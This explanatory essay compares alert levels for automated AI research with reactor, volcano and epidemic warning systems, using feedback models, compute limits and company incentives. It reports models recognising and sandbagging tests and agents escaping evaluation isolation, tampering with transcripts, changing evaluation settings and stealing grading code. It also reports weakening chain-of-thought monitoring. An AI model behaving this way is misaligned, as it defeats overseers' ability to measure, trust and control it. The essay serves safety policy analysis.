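AI research differs from reactors, epidemics and volcanoes in ways that could make an alert late or the response to it useless, even if alert levels of 17, 33 and 105 hours look like reactor trip settings. Some of these differences matter less than they seem, because people in at least one of the older fields face the same problem and cope with it.

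### An unobserved danger point

Nobody has yet seen automated AI research get out of control, so there are no past cases for estimating where the danger starts. Dotson and Peters could test their flood triggers on 16 floods, and Winson and colleagues could compare 194 eruptions. Reactor engineers have few meltdowns to learn from, but they understand the physics well enough to simulate an accident. Neither past cases nor simulations support the two-month danger point in the worked example.

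The danger may not start at a fixed level of capability. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) models feedback in AI research much as epidemiologists model an outbreak. Its reproduction number divides the speedup that a small gain in AI capability gives later research by the slowdown from that research becoming harder. If the gain raises research productivity by 12 percent and the harder problems lower it by 10 percent, the number is 1.2. Small gains grow from one generation of AI to the next when the number is above 1 and fade when it is below 1.

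The number can pass 1 at any level of capability. Of two companies whose models have the same time horizon, one could be above 1 and the other below because one is better at turning its models' work into improvements in the next model. Passing 1 also makes little visible difference at first. Growth just above 1 looks like ordinary progress, and a company that buys more computers can speed up a great deal while its number stays below 1.

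Learning from smaller accidents may also be harder in AI research. US regulators rewrote their emergency rules after Three Mile Island, which released little radiation. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, warns that self-improvement could make the jumps between AI releases so large that society would have no chance to learn from harm done by moderately powerful systems.

Still, people set useful alerts without knowing the danger point. The Army Corps of Engineers cannot say what water level would make a weak stretch of levee fail, but it starts patrols at 11 feet. Volcanologists also set alert levels without a critical reading for an eruption. The uncertainty rules out a precise margin between alert and danger point, so it makes sense to start inexpensive actions early enough to cover a wide range of possible danger points.

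### How fast the feedback runs

The need for an early alert depends heavily on whether automated research would keep accelerating. In *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025), the research organization Forethought made a detailed case that it could. The paper analyzes what would happen if AI automated all AI research while the stock of computers stayed fixed.

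Whether automated AI research accelerates or slows depends on how quickly good ideas run out. Suppose doubling the total amount of research ever done makes AI software four times as efficient. The same computers can then run four times as many AI researchers. The next doubling takes twice as much work, but with four times the researchers it takes half as long, so progress accelerates. If doubling the research made software only 1.4 times as efficient, the next doubling would take about 1.4 times as long, and progress would slow.

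Eth and Davidson count how many times software efficiency doubles for each doubling of research, which makes 1 the break-even point. For image recognition, they cite an estimate of 1.4, with a range from 0.8 to 2.4. They estimate 1 to 4 for AI software in general, after allowing for improvements that such figures leave out. But past researchers had more computing power every year, so they lower the range to 0.5 to 2 for a fixed stock of computers. They put the chance of an intelligence explosion under those conditions at 30 to 60 percent, if nobody acts to prevent it.

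Chan and colleagues use more recent central estimates of returns, from 1.2 to 1.9. If returns stayed that high after full automation and nothing else slowed it, AI progress would become ten times as fast as today's within about 18 months.

The most serious objection is that researchers need computers for experiments. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) estimated whether AI companies can make up for scarce computing power with more research labor. They can in one version of the paper's model, but in another, which accounts for the growing size of experiments on the most advanced AI systems, extra labor is worth almost nothing without extra computers. The data are too limited to settle which version is right.

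Eth and Davidson reply that better algorithms reduce the computing power each experiment needs, and that small experiments can predict the results of large ones. OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the computing power. However, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, writes in *An Alien Mind* (2026) that meaningful progress in algorithms tends to go with access to computing power. He still expects the current speed of progress to lead to self-improving AI.

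The table gives other possible limits. Most of the replies come from Chan and colleagues.

| Limit | Why it could slow progress | Reply |
|---|---|---|
| Data | The supply of internet data may grow too slowly to support even today's pace after 2028 | Models can learn from their own attempts where a computer can check the results, as in much AI research |
| Tasks that resist automation | People would have to do them, which would limit the overall pace | Fast enough automation could overcome this in theory, but nobody knows which tasks will stay difficult |
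| Training time | A large training run can take three months or more | Companies can improve an existing model without retraining it from the start, or make each run shorter |
| Adoption | Other industries may need time, data and experiments of their own before they can use the new systems | AI companies can use a new model in their own research almost immediately |

Training time may delay an explosion without preventing it. Eth and Davidson calculate that if the first training run after full automation takes two months and each later run takes 90 percent as long as the one before, any number of runs would fit into 20 months. At 75 percent, they would fit into eight months. Both totals come from applying the formula for shrinking doublings, D/(1 − r), to training runs.

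In Burtsev's model, the time it takes to develop and deploy a new AI model also limits how fast the feedback can run, and adding computers or researchers cannot raise that limit. The development cycle therefore slows AI research in roughly the way delayed neutrons slow a reactor. But companies can shorten the cycle and have good commercial reasons to do so, while reactor operators cannot change how long delayed neutrons take to appear.

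Slow adoption of AI would help the rest of the world more than the AI company itself. In a survey of more than 5,000 executives, nine out of ten said AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over three years. Toner and colleagues point out that such a lag could give governments time to respond even after AI companies had automated their research. But a model that sabotages the training of its successor can do so before any other industry has adopted it.

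### A 15 percent test of the feedback

Another way to judge the feedback is to measure how much each improvement in AI helps researchers. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) does this with the Epoch Capabilities Index, a scale that combines many benchmarks. The paper estimates that doubling the efficiency of AI algorithms adds about 4.5 points to a model's score. For the feedback to sustain itself, those points must also roughly double the productivity of AI research, a gain of about 15 percent per point.

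They then compare this with what happened. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when it was unclear whether AI helped engineers at all. Anthropic staff later estimated that AI had made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 percent per point, since 1.09 to the 16th power is about 4. An average gain of 15 percent per point would have raised productivity more than ninefold.

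Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is probably too high, which suggests that the feedback was not yet self-sustaining. But a recent change may not show up in an average. Suppose, for illustration, that productivity doubled over the first 12 points and doubled again over the last four. The recent gain would then be 19 percent per point, well above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues also think the gain per point has been rising. OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research computing used by coding agents had grown a hundredfold in six months.

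Forecasts vary as widely as the models. In August 2025, experts gave a median 20 percent chance, and superforecasters 8 percent, that growth in effective compute would triple in speed by 2029. In May 2026, Jack Clark of Anthropic gave a 60 percent chance that an AI system able to build its own successor would exist by the end of 2028. These forecasts are about different events, so they don't contradict each other, but someone planning a response would get very different deadlines from them.

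The estimates do not show that an explosion is coming, but they also give no good reason to assume that the doubling time will stay constant. An alert that relies on this assumption will come months late if the assumption is wrong.

### Models that affect their own measurement

An AI model can affect its own test results, unlike a river, which cannot change how its gauge works. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, which Mowshowitz quotes, reports more signs that the model recognized evaluations. The UK AI Security Institute reported in October 2026 that newer Claude models more often said they were in a test.

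If a model does worse on a capability test because it recognizes the test, the alert will come late. If it recognizes a safety test and behaves better than usual, the company may trust it too much. A model that cheats on a capability test by finding the answers can appear more capable than it is, which may set off a false alarm.

AI agents have also interfered with the systems around a test. In July 2026, OpenAI gave about 1,200 agents cybersecurity evaluations that they were supposed to complete in isolation. According to Chan and colleagues, the agents coordinated on a makeshift message board, obtained unauthorized internet access and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. They also tried to tamper with the transcripts of their work. METR's investigators thought the agents were mainly trying to learn how the scoring worked. OpenAI reported that five agents got into its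 research computers on July 19, changed evaluation settings and retrieved private grading code.

Researchers can detect such behaviour by reading a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out while working. OpenAI avoids rewarding or punishing this reasoning in training, because a model might then learn to hide what it is doing. But Pachocki reports that the method is becoming less reliable. Models increasingly mix their reasoning with messages to people and other AI systems, and OpenAI often has to supervise those messages. Models are also getting better at manipulating their own reasoning and can do more without writing it out.

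Reactor designers deal with unreliable instruments by combining several independent channels. AI companies can similarly combine test results with other measures, such as their spending on agents and the number of a model's suggestions that researchers have already adopted. A model that deliberately fails a test does not change either of these. But the channels have to be independent. If one model writes the test, takes it and checks the transcripts, a single fault could affect all three steps.

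Companies could also borrow the Alaska Volcano Observatory's "unassigned" category, which keeps a volcano with too few instruments from counting as quiet. If testers find that a model recognizes most of their tests, they should record its level as unknown instead of low and start the inexpensive actions anyway.

### A company that reads its own gauge

A reactor operator gains nothing from excessive pressure, and a volcanologist cannot make a volcano more active. An AI company, however, sells the capability being measured, so it wants that capability to rise. The company also sets the alert threshold, takes the measurements and pays for any response.

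This gives the company a reason not to declare that it has reached a threshold. GovAI reports that Anthropic made this argument about its own earlier policy, under which a declaration could have required very costly safeguards or even a pause. Anthropic dropped the pause commitment in February 2026 and announced in November that it had met its threshold for automated research. One case proves little, but it is consistent with companies declaring more readily when the consequences for them are lighter.

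Nuclear operators also read their own instruments and declare their own emergencies, but they have less freedom because the NRC approves important settings and stations resident inspectors at the plants. Chan and colleagues suggest that governments consider a similar arrangement for AI, with outside auditors or supervisors working inside some companies.

Volcano observatories have a different kind of independence, since the scientists who set the alert level generally do not own the hotels that lose business when it rises. They can still face pressure, as the US Geological Survey did at Mammoth Lakes, but the angry residents there could not set the level themselves.

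The closest precedent for an AI company may be a government that has to report an outbreak in its own country. The government controls most of the evidence, and it may lose trade and tourism if it reports honestly. WHO can partly compensate by using evidence from elsewhere. For example, infections among travellers in Uganda suggested that Congo's Ebola outbreak was larger than the confirmed count. Outsiders can test AI models too, but usually only after release, and companies may use a model internally for months before that.

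Anthropic has argued that broader outside review is not feasible because no well-established organizations exist to do it. GovAI replies that Anthropic could help create them by committing to work with them. METR's 11-week assessment shows that detailed outside review is possible, but METR depended on Anthropic for access and could not publish much of the evidence. An inspector with legal powers would be in a stronger position.

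### Rivals that keep going

Shutting down a faulty reactor reduces the danger even if every other reactor keeps running, but when an AI company pauses, a rival may reach the same danger point a few months later. Chan and colleagues cite an estimate that open models, which anyone can download, are about four months behind the best closed ones. If the leading company stopped for six months and the others kept their pace, even the developers of open models could overtake it.

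GovAI considers this a real problem, and prefers Anthropic's openness about it to a promise that the company would not keep. But it thinks a company should campaign harder for regulation if it believes only regulation can solve the problem.

Burtsev's model suggests that one company stopping alone could sometimes help. Companies learn from each other's papers, software and former staff, so the whole industry can have self-amplifying feedback even when no single company does. Suppose two companies each have a reproduction number of 0.7 from their own work, and each gains another 0.4 from the other's improvements. Together they have a reproduction number of 1.1, and small gains grow. If one stops, the other is left with 0.7 and the feedback fades. If each company had a number of 1.2 by itself, stopping one would not be enough. Nobody has measured these numbers, so it is unclear which case is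 closer to reality.

Companies are more likely to slow down together if each can check what the others are doing. Eth and Davidson expect disclosure to make further agreements easier, because companies will worry less that a competitor is secretly pulling ahead. Chan and colleagues want governments to prepare ways to verify such agreements, but warn that a badly designed system could let a government slow every company except a favoured one.

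The inexpensive early steps, such as recording what agents may do, cost a company little even if nobody else follows.

### When a pause moves the work

A pause in AI training frees computers that can then run something else, as OpenAI found in the summer of 2026. A reactor shutdown has no equivalent, because the neutrons do not move to another reactor when control rods stop the chain reaction.

On July 20, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, OpenAI shut down a service it used for training. It then restored the service with tighter restrictions and paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. The computing power used for reinforcement learning fell sharply. Some work on Astra continued, mostly to test the new safety and security measures.

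From August 7, OpenAI required Astra work to move to more secure environments, which had a different effect. In the following week, computing for Astra-class models fell by a further 59.2 percent, but computing for other models rose by 17.2 percent, offsetting about 85 percent of the decline. These figures imply that Astra-class models had been using about a quarter of the computing in the workloads OpenAI analysed, and that the total fell by about 2 percent.

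OpenAI introduced the August restriction because Astra might have dangerous cybersecurity abilities, and moving computers to other models did reduce the work on Astra outside secure environments. But it would be a poor way to slow AI research as a whole, since researchers could use the freed computers to find better algorithms and apply them to Astra later.

The July shutdown reduced the total because it affected a service that many projects shared. A halt at the 105-hour level would similarly have to limit the computing power for all capability research, or specify what the freed computers may be used for. Safety testing would be an obvious use, as it was in July. Chan and colleagues suggest working with data centres to develop ways to pause particular research workloads. If those pauses are too narrow, the research will probably move elsewhere.

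Eth and Davidson estimate that if companies stopped adding computers after fully automating AI research, better software alone could still produce about a year's worth of progress at today's overall pace, even without an intelligence explosion. AI research would therefore need attention after a halt, just as a reactor does because it keeps producing heat after it shuts down.

### What carries over

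People can stop AI training, so an alert for AI research can trigger action against the hazard itself, as a reactor trip does. A volcano alert can only help people get out of the way. OpenAI's July shutdown shows that a company can stop a large part of its training, but no alert level required the shutdown, and it came after the agents had broken in.

Margins also carry over, although the danger point has to be assumed. In 2025, Eth and Davidson proposed that companies agree not to build systems that push software progress past some multiple of its recent pace, such as five times, until they had certain protections in place. These would include security against hostile states and models that try to copy themselves out, safeguards to keep misaligned AI from corrupting later models, and outside approval of major decisions. Companies would monitor whether the pace was coming within a buffer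 of the limit. If the danger point were fivefold, Anthropic's threshold of a doubling would be a fairly early alert.

Alarms based on a rate of change are useful for AI research too, but they can mislead. In Burtsev's model, fast progress is neither necessary nor sufficient for self-amplifying feedback. A large purchase of computers could set off a false alarm, and feedback just past the critical point might not set off any alarm.

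Companies could reduce both errors by also measuring how much each new model raises research productivity and comparing the result with a break-even value, such as Cunningham and colleagues' 15 percent. This would require data that companies mostly keep private. Cunningham and colleagues ask them for the growth in algorithmic efficiency, the share of technical advances that AI produces, and how research spending is split among people, experiments and AI agents.

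Agreeing on actions beforehand may matter even more for AI research than for reactors. Chan and colleagues want governments to prepare measures in advance and activate them as evidence appears, because ordinary policymaking is slow. The evidence will probably be incomplete, as it was at Pinatubo.

### Sceptics and company insiders

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor see AI as a "normal technology", whose effects will spread gradually as people and institutions adapt to it. Toner and colleagues adapt two of Kapoor's diagrams to illustrate two sceptical views from their workshop. One is that tasks AI cannot do will limit the overall pace of research. The other is that people will remain central even if research moves very quickly.

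If either picture is right, stopping training at a time horizon of 105 hours could delay useful research for little benefit. The first two specimen levels would be much easier to defend, because they would help test the sceptics' view. Toner and colleagues suggest watching whether researchers keep taking on new kinds of work as AI takes over the old ones. A company that already records how its researchers spend their time could use those records to check this.

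People inside the companies also disagree about how to respond, but some of the most senior are openly worried. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* has 22 authors, including Clark, Pachocki and two of the most prominent academic researchers, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. It calls for urgent preparation while accepting that an explosion may not happen.

In September 2026, Pachocki wrote that no company had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to continue "responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer." He hopes that voluntary slowdowns will become common until companies share a set of safety requirements. He also wants frameworks such as OpenAI's and Anthropic's to become widely mandated conditions for further development that auditors, governments or international bodies could enforce.

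Pachocki's essay appeared three days after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*. It also gives a case for continuing, since Pachocki thinks the best reason to train much smarter models quickly is to build defences against other AI systems. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, calls this circular, because the proposed answer to powerful AI is more powerful AI.

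The two positions are compatible if the need for defences justifies some further training but not the fastest possible pace. But Pachocki does not say how far confidence in monitoring would have to fall before OpenAI slowed down. Without a set threshold, the company would have to decide this while its competitors were still training.
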